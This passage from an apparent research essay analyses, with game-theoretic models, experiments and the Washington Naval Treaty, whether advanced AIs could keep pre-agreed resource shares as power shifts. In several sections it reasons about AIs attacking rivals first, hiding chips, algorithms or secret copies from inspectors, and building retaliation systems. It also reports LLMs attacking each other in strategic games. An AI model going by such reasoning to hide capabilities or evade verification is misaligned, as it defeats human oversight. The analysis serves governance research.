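and A expects the same. A binding even split would give each of them 550, so both prefer it to a war.

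If nothing binds A, however, it will not settle for half of the later 1,000. By then A could expect 640 from a war, and B only 160. If A can name the terms, it will leave B with 160, just enough to keep B from fighting. A can offer B at most all of today's 100 in advance, which would bring B's total to 260. B therefore does better to attack today, while the odds are still even.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this a commitment problem. Both sides in his model know each other's strength and motives, and both would like to avoid the cost of a war. The declining side attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked later. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have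 held it to that promise once it was stronger. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any of them succeeds.

B's total of 260 depends on A being able to name the later terms. Other ways of dividing the later 1,000 leave B with more:

| How the parties divide the later 1,000 | B's part | B's total with all of today's 100 | Does B attack? |
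|---|---|---|---|
| A names the terms | 160 | 260 | Yes |
| They split the surplus from peace equally | 260 | 360 | Yes |
| Outside-option rule | 360 | 460 | No |

Under the outside-option rule, A gets only the 640 it could win by fighting, and B gets the rest. That is enough to keep the peace today, so in this example, whether the parties fight now depends on the bargaining custom they expect to follow later.

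No custom helps if the shift in power is large enough. Under Powell's (2006) general condition, war is unavoidable when the increase in what the rising side can secure by force exceeds the surplus from peace. Here A can secure 440 today and 640 later, an increase of 200, while the surplus is 1,100 − 880 = 220. If B's chance of winning were to fall below 17.5%, the increase would exceed 220, and even the most generous division A would later accept would leave B with less than 440.

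The speed of the shift also matters. If resources worth 400, instead of 100, arrived before A grew, A could give B all 400 now and 160 later. B would get 560 in total, as much as it could expect from attacking, even though A would still set the later terms.

A rising party may also gain by limiting its own growth. If A could stop growing when B still had a 42.5% chance of winning, B would get 340 of the later resources and 100 today, which matches the 440 it could get by attacking. A would keep 660 instead of the 440 it could expect from a war. Fearon compared this to the European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well. For AIs, the equivalent might be a cap on new computing power, but B would need a way to check that A was keeping to it.

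### First strikes, staged mergers and the cost of staying armed

A split can fail even when neither side grows stronger, if striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the prize is 100, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, each expects 52 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 can give both of them that much. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

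Fearon doubted that the advantage of attacking first causes many wars between states on its own. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason this way, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. An AI that could disable a rival with a single cyberattack might have a much larger advantage.

A merger may also create a sudden shift in power if the parties hand over their resources in stages. States face this problem when they bargain over land that has military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. According to Powell, Fearon proved that such bargaining need not end in war if each concession changes the odds of winning one only gradually. The side receiving the concessions keeps asking for more, but never enough to make the other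 fight, so the original split changes even though the two sides stay at peace.

A large jump in one side's odds of winning can still cause a war. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Two AIs merging in stages would therefore do better to transfer their weapons and data centres in many small steps than to have one side hand over something decisive first.

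Staying armed to protect a split is also expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell found that when both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war if their combined spending on deterrence uses a larger share of resources than a war would destroy. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of their combined resources, and each side had to spend an eighth of that total on arms, they would spend a quarter between them and could not keep the peace for long. A completed merger ends this expense because the merged agent has no rival to deter.

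A side that is far ahead may want a war from the start. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, studied rivals that buy equipment in advance and pay for further effort only if they fight. Suppose the prize is 100 and one side's efforts count for four times as much as the other's. With one set of values for their model, the results are:

| What both sides expect | Equipment (stronger, weaker) | Stronger side's part of the prize | Stronger side's net payoff |
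|---|---|---|---|
| A negotiated split | 8, 8 | 80 | 72 |
| A war | 5, 0.3 | 94, on average | 83 |

The weaker side buys equipment to improve its terms when it expects to negotiate, but buys almost none when it expects a war it will probably lose. In that war, the stronger side wins so often and needs so little equipment that it prefers fighting, even after paying for it. It would refuse any fixed share below 83. The model leaves out war damage, which would make fighting less attractive.

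### Shares that move only when they have to

Economists have studied a milder form of the same problem in villages where households help each other through bad harvests without enforceable contracts. A household with a good harvest may prefer to keep it rather than share it. Suppose two households harvest 100 sacks in total each year, and a fair coin decides which gets 80 and which gets 20. Both have logarithmic utility, so each values keeping its own harvest every year as much as a guaranteed 40 sacks a year. Both would therefore prefer to split the total equally and get 50.

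A household with 80 sacks still has a reason to refuse to share. Suppose a household that refuses is on its own from then on, and each household values next year's utility at 90% of this year's. Refusing after a good harvest is then worth as much as getting 43 sacks every year. Any fixed split that gives each household at least 43 sacks a year can therefore last without enforcement.

Now suppose the households start with a 70–30 split in favour of the first. This split lasts as long as the first household has the good harvests. When the second household harvests 80 for the first time, it will leave unless it gets at least 43. The efficient response is to raise its share to 43. After that, neither household has a reason to leave, so the shares stay at 57–43.

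When commitment is limited, shares generally stay fixed until one party would do better by leaving, then move just enough to keep that party in, and stay at the new level until another party would leave. An early draft of *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, by Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, describes the efficient arrangement for two households as a simple updating rule. The same rule could govern a merger agreement. With logarithmic utility, a party's share equals its weight, so both would stay constant except when a party was about to leave.

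The shares settle only if the households are patient enough. If they valued next year's utility half as much as this year's, refusing to share after a good harvest would be worth 57 sacks a year, and no fixed split gives both households that much. Their best arrangement would give about 70 sacks each year to whichever household had the good harvest. *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proves a general version of this result: efficient arrangements always lead to complete sharing in the long run if people are patient enough, and never do otherwise.

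Studies of village economies find that a household's consumption rises and falls with its own income, which would not happen if the village pooled all its risks. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) proposes limited commitment as an explanation for this incomplete sharing and tests it on three Indian villages.

These models suit parties whose luck keeps changing. The household with the good harvest shares because it may need help next year. If a household that harvests 80 sacks has a 90% chance of doing so again the next year, refusing to share is worth 51 sacks a year, even if the household is as patient as before, so a fixed even split fails. An AI that takes a permanent lead is in an even stronger position because it never expects to need help.

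For A and B, the rule would keep A's share of the later resources at 50% until A could get more by fighting, then raise it to 64%. B would accept this if it also got at least 80 of today's 100. Peace would last, but A would profit from having grown. A might also demand more than 640, since it can expect B to give in once B's only alternative is a war worth 160 to B. A would gain nothing from this demand if B could commit to fighting rather than accepting less than 360, so B also has a commitment problem.

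### Reopening a deal made behind a veil

The game theorist Ken Binmore asked what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance if nothing could enforce the agreement afterwards. In his account, anyone who dislikes their position once the veil lifts can call for everyone to go back behind it and choose again. He concluded that an agreement people can reopen has to give everyone equal gains, whereas an enforceable one can maximise total gains, as Harsanyi proposed.

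Take the two AIs that divided 100 units of matter, where A's utility was the number of units it got and B's was 10 × ln(1 + x) for x units. The two kinds of agreement would give them:

| Agreement | Units (A, B) | Utility (A, B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable, with the highest total | 91, 9 | 91, 23 | 57 |
| Open to being reopened | 41, 59 | 41, 41 | 41 |

Before they know their positions, both prefer the first agreement. But whoever turns out to be B gets 23, and would rather choose again with an even chance of becoming A. Only the split with equal utilities gives neither of them a reason to choose again. The right to reopen the agreement therefore leaves each of them 16 worse off on average.

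A rule of equal gains can still reward power. If the parties measure their gains from their outside options when they reopen the agreement, they are splitting the surplus, the standard formula that encouraged the most arming. To avoid this, they would have to fix the starting point for measuring gains as well as the right to reopen.

It is also unclear why a party that knows its position would go back behind the veil. Binmore saw the veil as a custom people use to choose among arrangements that are already self-enforcing. Humans who share a sense of fairness might follow this custom, but an AI that had grown stronger would need some other reason to.

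### When the last division sets the next one

Precedent may give each side a reason to resist a demand for new terms. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new prize in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of half or more. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the prize, they lose that period's prize. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded. If both stay flexible, they repeat the division from the last period in which they did not clash.

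Without that last feature, nobody would commit to a moderate demand, because a player that commits at all does best to demand everything when today's division has no effect on tomorrow's. Pei showed that this lowers the players' combined payoff. With square-root utility, for instance, an even split would give them a combined payoff of about 1.41 per period, but they get at most 1 in such a game.

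When past divisions affect later bargaining, patient players can do almost as well as under a binding even split. In the equilibrium Pei built from an even split, a player that concedes everything once loses much more than that period's prize. It can expect close to nothing from then on, while its rival can expect almost the entire prize in every later period, so each player insists on half. If a commitment costs 1% of the prize and each player values the next period's prize at 99% of this one's, Pei's equations imply that each demands half about 98% of the time, stays flexible about 2% of the time, and demands everything only about once in 7,000 periods.

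In many theories of this kind, the threat of wasted resources deters players from cheating. That threat is hard to believe, since both players would rather renegotiate than carry it out. Pei's equilibria nearly avoid this problem because, whatever has happened before, the players expect to waste very little and so could gain almost nothing by renegotiating.

An even split is only one possible outcome in this game, and players who expect a less cooperative one may get it. The players have equal power in every period, and neither can conquer the other. Each can at most spoil the current prize. Pei's result explains how an even split might survive a demand not backed by greater strength, but it does not cover an AI that could get more than half by fighting. The result also requires repeated divisions, so it applies to the years before a merger but not to a single handover of everything.

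### Agreements among several parties

With more than two parties, some may merge early and others later. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models this process. Players sign binding agreements, and groups that have already signed one can join larger agreements. The main example is countries that link their carbon markets. The members of a new agreement divide whatever it adds to their joint payoff, compared with their situation just before signing.

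Heitzig proved that an agreement covering all players lasts, however patient they are and whether leaving requires everyone's consent or only one member's. A member that could gain by breaking up one of the smaller agreements inside the larger one could have done so before the larger one formed, and would then have had no reason to sign it.

It is harder to show that such an agreement will form. In one of Heitzig's examples, four players can produce 256 together. If all four sign at once, players 1 and 2 get only 4 each and the others get 116 and 132. If players 1 and 2 form a pair first, they get 120 each and the others get nothing. A general agreement signed after that would divide the remaining 16 equally, giving players 1 and 2 a total of 124 each and the others 4 each. Each pair therefore has a reason to improve its own position first and to veto any general agreement that starts from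 a position favouring the other pair. Patience makes this worse, because patient players lose little by waiting for better terms.

In an earlier version of the model, these four players formed and dissolved pairs forever. Heitzig has since tightened the conditions under which players agree to a move and proved that no such cycle can now follow a fixed schedule. He leaves open whether players could cycle at random. Three players always reach a general agreement, apart from some cases involving ties. Any number of players also do so if they divide long-term gains instead of immediate ones and every agreement benefits its members as a group in the long run.

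None of this shows that an agreement would survive one side growing stronger. In Heitzig's model, payoffs depend only on which agreements are in force, so nobody becomes stronger over time. Suppose two AIs can each produce 30 alone and 100 together, and they agree on 50 each. Neither wants to leave. If one of them later grows until it can produce 60 alone, it does want to leave. The model also rules out renegotiating the shares inside an existing agreement. Heitzig says this is the assumption he would least like to defend and the first he would relax.

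### Deals with an expiry date

Parties that are unsure about the distant future might agree on shares for a limited time. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and that the parties could negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if either side misjudged its interests. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

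But if strength will decide the next deal, both sides have a reason to build up their strength before the current one ends. Forethought warns that this race could make the original deal collapse, and that a party that is ahead at the renegotiation will get terms that reflect its lead. If A had grown stronger by the time its deal with B expired, B would be no safer than if there had been no deal at all.

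The benefit of a temporary deal depends on how patient the parties are. Suppose the same amount of resources arrives every year forever, and two sides divide them equally for 20 years. They then compete once for everything that follows, each spending a quarter of its value on arms:

| Yearly discount | Value of the years after expiry | Total spent on arms with a 20-year deal | Total spent on arms with no deal |
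|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 18% | 50% |
| 1% | 82% | 41% | 50% |

The percentages are fractions of the present value of all the resources. The deal prevents most of the waste when the parties discount the future heavily, but it mainly postpones the race when they are patient AIs.

A review of the shares is safer than an expiry date if the old shares stay in force until both sides agree to change them. The stronger side can still threaten to fight, but it cannot get new terms just by waiting for the deal to expire.

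### When a fixed split needs no enforcement

An even split gives a leader no reason to start a war if the leader expects no more than half the prize from fighting. How far ahead it can be depends on how destructive the war would be. In the contest formula, where a side's odds equal its part of the total arms, the limits are:

| Part of the prize a war would destroy | Highest odds at which the leader accepts half | Leader's arms compared with its rival's |
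|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 1.25 times |
| 20% | 62.5% | 1.67 times |
| 30% | 71% | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 83% | 5 times |
| 50% | 100% | Any lead |

These limits assume that the parties value resources linearly. Parties that fear losing everything would tolerate a larger gap. If striking first improves a party's odds of winning, the parties have to calculate the limits using the odds of winning by surprise attack.

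The old split must also remain in place when one side rejects a demand to change it. Suppose A and B split a prize of 100 evenly, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and A has a 60% chance of winning. A expects 48 from fighting, so if B refuses to renegotiate, A does better to keep its 50. But if A can seize more and leave B to decide whether to fight, B will accept almost any share above the 32 it expects from a war. Fearon's rising state has this power, because it can change the division by itself in every period. Two AIs could reduce the danger by placing the resources under joint control, so that neither could take more without the other's cooperation.

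Both sides must expect these conditions to last. If B knows that A's lead will soon pass the limit, B may attack before it does. Forethought suggests that two powers could avoid this by growing in proportion and retaliating against small violations. For this to work, it says, each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future.

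Suppose two parties agree to split resources worth 100 a year equally, but one of them could seize everything for a year before its rival responded. A war at even odds would follow, and each side would then expect 40 a year. Cheating would gain the party 50 in the first year and lose it 10 in every later year. The party does better by keeping the agreement if it values each year's resources at more than five-sixths of the previous year's. But if the seizure also made it certain to win the war, it would get 80 a year afterwards and would gain by cheating however patient it was.

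Some treaties limit defences as well as weapons so that each side stays vulnerable to retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did this by restricting American and Soviet missile defences. Forethought thinks two powers might similarly each keep a way to disable the other's capabilities, but warns that one side might secretly build the technology it needs to break away.

In a merger, an agreed split has to survive only until the parties have handed over everything, because after that neither has an army with which to demand new terms. If A and B could merge today with equal shares, each would get 550, and A would never grow strong enough to expect 640 from a war. If they signed today but merged only after A had grown, the same split would need enforcement.

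## Experiments and treaties: do people and states keep shares fixed in advance?

A direct test of a fixed split would need two parties who agree on shares, a later shift in power, and a real chance for the stronger party to demand more. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these. States have sometimes met all three conditions, but those cases are hard to interpret because so much else was happening at the same time.

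### Rejecting a good offer because of the next one

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem on 72 students. In each pair, player A proposed how to divide a dollar and player B accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, a lottery cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner the whole dollar in that round and every later one. Both players knew that A's chance of winning the lottery would rise from 30% in the first round to 70% in all later rounds. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 30% for half the students and 70% for the rest.

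Player B is therefore strong at first but about to become weak. With a 70% chance of continuing, the game lasts 3⅓ rounds on average, and B expects $2.13 from choosing the lottery at once. If B accepts an offer instead, A can give B at most the whole first dollar and will then leave B only 24 cents a round. B would expect at most $1.56 in total, and so should reject every offer. With a 30% chance of continuing, the later rounds matter less, and B should accept about 73 cents or more. For these numbers, B should start rejecting every offer once the chance of another round passes 50%.

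Each student played every other student in the session, then went through all the pairings again. In the second run, students rejected these fractions of first-round offers:

| Offer to B | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is weak evidence, but the difference for generous offers is clear. In the first run, there was almost no difference across all offers, so the students seem to have needed practice to anticipate what would follow. Even after practice, many accepted offers they should have rejected according to the theory.

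The students could not sign an agreement that fixed the split for every round. Any such agreement that gave B between 64% and 76% of each dollar would have been better for both players than an immediate lottery. An even split would have failed because B was already strong when the game began. At the start, both would have preferred a split that gave B 70% to the lottery, but from the second round A would have expected $2.13 from the lottery and only $1 from keeping the agreement. Tingley left for later work possible remedies such as outside institutions or letting the players talk.

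Here a longer future made fighting more likely, although people often expect repeated dealings to encourage cooperation. The finding is a bad sign for AIs that expect to exist for a very long time. They would probably also need less practice than the students did to foresee the later rounds. The result would change if the AIs could commit to later terms in advance.

### Fixed prices and grievances

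Parties may also damage a deal they resent, even when they lose by it. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) studied this in *Contracts as Reference Points* with 328 students in Zurich, who acted as buyers and sellers. Each buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract. Under the rigid contract, an auction between two sellers fixed the price in advance. Under the flexible contract, the auction fixed only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the actual price after both sides had learned the seller's costs.

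The seller then delivered normal or low quality. Low quality reduced the good's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller an extra 5, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. When costs were low, the results were:

| Contract | Average price | Sellers who delivered normal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, price set by auction | 41 | 94% |
| Flexible, minimum set by auction | 51 | 75% |
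| Rigid, price drawn at random | 41 | 84% |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but damaged the deal more often. At a price of 41, the buyer got 99 of the 120 that the trade produced and the seller got only 21, yet sellers rarely objected if competition had fixed that price beforehand. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the contract becomes a reference point. People compare what they get with what the contract could have given them, and a fixed-price contract could not have given them a better price.

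Rigid contracts also prevented some trades. One time in five, the seller's costs jumped to 80, which the fixed price could not cover, so no trade took place. Averaged over the low-cost and high-cost cases, the two sides together earned about 96 under either contract. The losses from missed trades were about as large as those from sabotage and from trading at high cost.

This suggests stating a merger's weights as numbers instead of leaving a range for the stronger party to choose from later. But two AIs that can merge only with each other have no auction to make the numbers look legitimate, so the random-price treatment may be the better comparison. The sellers also had no way to reopen a fixed price, and none of them became stronger after signing. The experiment therefore shows that people resent fixed terms less, but not that they would keep them when they could get better ones.

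It is also unclear whether AIs would hold grudges. Students in the outside-option experiment in Oslo walked away from deals that selfish bargainers would have accepted. An AI trained on human writing might pick up similar habits, whereas an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would sabotage a deal only if that produced more of them.

### Choosing a rule, then working under it

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In a setup close to Rawls's veil of ignorance, most groups had to agree on a rule for distributing income before any member knew what their own income would be. The main options were to maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, or maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between top and bottom.

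Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, as Harsanyi's argument suggests. Only one chose Rawls's rule of raising the lowest income as far as possible.

In 28 of the experiments, the students then corrected spelling mistakes in dense sociological texts for three rounds, and the experimenters applied a rule that taxed the high earners to top up the low ones. The students had not known what the task would be, so they could not have predicted who would do well. Earnings were very unequal, with $2.50 for a student who found five mistakes in a round and $13 for one who found ten. In ten of these groups the experimenters imposed the guaranteed minimum, and in the other eighteen the students chose their own rule.

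Support for the guaranteed minimum barely changed once people knew where they stood. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did so afterwards. Those who paid the taxes were about as satisfied at the end as at the start. Nor did redistribution make people work less:

| Average corrections per round | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers, group chose the rule | 7.5 | 8.3 |
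| Taxpayers, rule imposed | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Recipients, group chose the rule | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Recipients, rule imposed | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The largest improvement came from low earners who had helped to choose their rule. Only 21 students were low earners under an imposed rule, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

This is the most encouraging of the three studies, because people who did well after the veil lifted kept supporting a rule that cost them money. But they had no second vote and could not opt out of the taxes. The experimenters enforced the rule throughout, the stakes were small, and the experiment lasted only one session. The rule was also mild. High earners kept everything above the tax needed to fund the minimum, so they still gained by earning more, and the rule was not accumulation-neutral. Most groups discussed incentives and wanted to preserve them.

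### Language models as bargainers

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's choice behind the veil with groups of language models. The models also preferred the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and agreed on it more uniformly than the human groups did. Their judgments depended on which model the researchers used and which language they used to describe each model's assigned character. If two AIs relied on a veil to reach the same answer, they might therefore get different answers for reasons unrelated to fairness.

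Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether models attack each other. In each period of a game, two models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended after any attack. Each model did best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while it held back, and both preferred mutual restraint to mutual attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games in all:

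| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two models, unknown length | 65% |
| Three models | 81% |
| Two models, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two models that could exchange messages | 42.5% |

The messages were not binding, but they still prevented about a third of the wars. The result for games of known length may matter for mergers, because two AIs that agree to hand over their resources on a fixed date each know when their last chance to attack will come. Each may then attack earlier because it expects the other to. Chupilkin could read each model's stated reasons, but the model's opponent could not, so the experiment does not show what would happen if AIs could inspect each other's plans.

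Other experiments vary the parties' bargaining positions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) has models negotiate over a house and gives them unequal outside options and different amounts of time pressure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies the patience of models bargaining in a supply chain and compares the results with a known equilibrium. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has six agents form teams to answer questions, with two agents running on each of three older models, then checks whether any agent would rather switch teams.

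None of these five experiments tests a split agreed in advance. In the game that Deck and colleagues adapted, the chosen rule determines the payoffs automatically, so nobody can break it. Chupilkin lists shifting power as a subject for later work. Researchers could easily adapt Tingley's game to run this test. Two models would agree on a split for all rounds, one would become stronger, and the researchers would check whether its later proposals gave it a larger share. They could then repeat the game with a binding contract, or show each model the other's reasoning. But a model that keeps to the split in a short game may not do so when the stakes are real.

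### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have fixed shares in advance with far more at stake. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, convened a conference in Washington. He proposed that the three countries scrap many ships and, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*, build no new battleships for ten years. The resulting treaty of February 1922 set their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. It required its signatories to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of large warships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

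Hughes based the ratio on existing fleets, including ships already under construction. Countries had almost no warning of this reference date, so they couldn't start new ships to improve their share, but they could still argue about the ships they had. Japan had completed the battleship *Mutsu* only weeks earlier, and the Americans listed it as unfinished and due for scrapping. Japan insisted on keeping it and gave up an older ship instead. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

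Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Its planners thought a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. A ratio of 10:7 would make the American fleet 43% stronger, and 10:6 would make it 67% stronger. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60% if pressed, so Hughes held firm. In return for Japan accepting 60%, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. This made an attack on Japan harder whatever the ratio. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismissed the argument over the ratio as a cloud of dust that hid Japan's real aim.

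The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. It did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. It did cap each cruiser at 10,000 tons, and navies began to build cruisers up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to extend the limits but failed, mainly because the Americans and the British disagreed about cruisers.

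A conference in London in 1930 succeeded. It extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and set limits for the smaller ships, though France and Italy did not accept these:

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battle cruisers (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
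| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which kept Japan above 70% in that class for several years. Japan thus won better terms for the new categories, while the battleship ratio stayed the same.

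In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. It then demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and left the next London conference in January 1936 when they refused. The limits expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship about 1.8 times as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Like OpenAI when it replaced its profit cap, Japan had left in a way the original terms permitted.

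### What the fixed ratio did

The battleship ratio lasted almost 15 years and stopped the race in the ships it covered, but states then competed in the ships it left out. An agreement between AIs to fix their shares of computing power could fail in the same way if they raced to improve their algorithms or build robots instead. A fixed weight in a merged agent is harder to get around because it applies to everything the agent does. But the treaty set shares of weapons rather than shares of a prize, so it is better evidence about arms limits before a merger than about weights after one.

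Japan withdrew from the treaty, although the theory of commitment problems would predict that the United States, the country with the most room to grow, would be the one to leave. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* describes a Japanese officer, the future admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who wanted to stay in. Yamamoto had served in Washington and believed that American industry could outbuild Japan by far more than 5 to 3. On that view, the treaty's ratio gave Japan a larger share than an open race would have.

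### Domestic politics and verification

One reason the United States did not demand better terms is that its voters did not want to pay for a larger navy. According to the U.S. Navy's account of the conference, they had rejected President Wilson's agenda, which included more than 50 major new ships. Congress left much of the American allowance unbuilt until 1934, while Japan built close to its limits, so the actual balance moved towards Japan even though the agreed ratio stayed fixed. American restraint is therefore weak evidence that a strong party will keep to a fixed share when it would like more.

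In Japan, the navy was divided over the treaties from the start. The government accepted the 1930 terms over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, later that year. Opponents of the limits then forced many supporters of the limits out of the navy. When Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, it had the same interests at stake as when it signed in 1922, but different people were judging them. An AI with stable goals would not have this problem, but one whose developers could retrain or replace it might.

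The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The powers reported their own ships to each other, and this worked fairly well for battleships, which take years to build in large shipyards. It worked less well for details that outsiders could not see. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, and after the limits lapsed Japan hid the true size of the *Yamato*. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as shipyards, but a better algorithm or a secret copy of an AI is much easier to hide. AIs that could inspect each other's code and hardware might do better than the navies did, if neither could hide part of itself.

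The two years' notice was useful because warships were slow to build. The *Yamato* took about four years, so the other navies had time to respond before it entered service. An AI might need only weeks to gain a decisive lead over another, and a notice period would protect the weaker AI only if it were longer than that.

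## Enforcing pre-agreed shares among advanced AI systems

The powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty could respond to a violation only by building more ships. Advanced AI systems may have better ways to enforce agreed shares, such as building a common successor or reading each other's code. These methods differ in what the parties must verify and in how strong one side can become before it gains by breaking the deal.

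Suppose again that the prize is 100 and a war would destroy 20. Without enforcement, a leader that values resources linearly honors an even split until it has 1.67 times its rival's arms. An enforcement device has to raise that limit, and the parties have to install it before the leader's advantage reaches 1.67.

### A successor that receives everything

Once two AIs have handed everything to a successor, neither is left to demand new terms. Before the handover, they have to verify the successor's goals, which Dai thought easier than verifying those of an existing AI.

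They also have to verify that both have handed everything over. Suppose A secretly keeps back 5 of the 100 units. The successor divides the other 95 equally, so A's goals receive 52.5 units instead of 50. A gains only 2.5 units, and under the contest formula its 5 hidden units would have only a 5% chance of defeating the other 95. A hidden reserve becomes dangerous if a small force can defeat a large one, for instance by corrupting the successor's software.

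The transfer itself is riskier. If B gives up its weapons first, A can cancel the merger and attack. Transferring weapons in many small steps would reduce this risk, but some weapons cannot be divided. The two could instead design the successor to take control of both arsenals at the same moment, and to stay inactive unless both transfers succeed. Each would still need evidence that the successor controlled the other's weapons.

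### Balanced growth and hidden computing power

Parties that are not ready to merge could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. According to Forethought, this depends on holdings being visible and no single step being decisive. For AI, the most visible holdings are chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could manage the first two. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory they require, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. In a monitored data centre, they could cut the power as a last resort. Hidden sites are the weakest point, and they become harder to find as they get smaller:

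| Size, in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected if its owner actively hid it. They estimate that even a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for.

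Hiding some chips would be tolerable if strength depended only on the number of chips. Suppose A and B each declare 10 million chips and A hides another million. A's chance of winning rises only to 52%. But if A finds an algorithm that doubles what each of its chips can do, its chance rises to 67% without any new chips, and it gains by breaking an even split. Algorithmic progress also lets smaller sites do dangerous work, so inspectors have to search for smaller and smaller buildings.

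Better enforcement tools may come too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that most of the feasible ones support monitoring or administrative rules. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development, including meters built into chips, proofs of what a developer has trained, and hardware off-switches.

### Systems that bind their own builder

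A party could also build AI systems that act against it if it cheats, for example by damaging its resources. Forethought suggests giving AIs the authority to retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system applied this idea to nuclear weapons, but an AI could scale its response to the violation.

Such a penalty has the same effect as a more destructive war. Suppose A's own systems would destroy 10 units of its winnings, on top of the 20 lost in the fighting. A would then keep to an even split until it had 2.5 times B's arms. If the systems would destroy 30 units, A could never gain by fighting, because even certain victory would leave it with 50, the same as its share of the even split.

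B has to verify that A's system would carry out the penalty and that A cannot switch it off. A false alarm would also destroy resources, so a large penalty is safe only if the system almost never makes mistakes. Once A is ahead, it has little reason to install the system.

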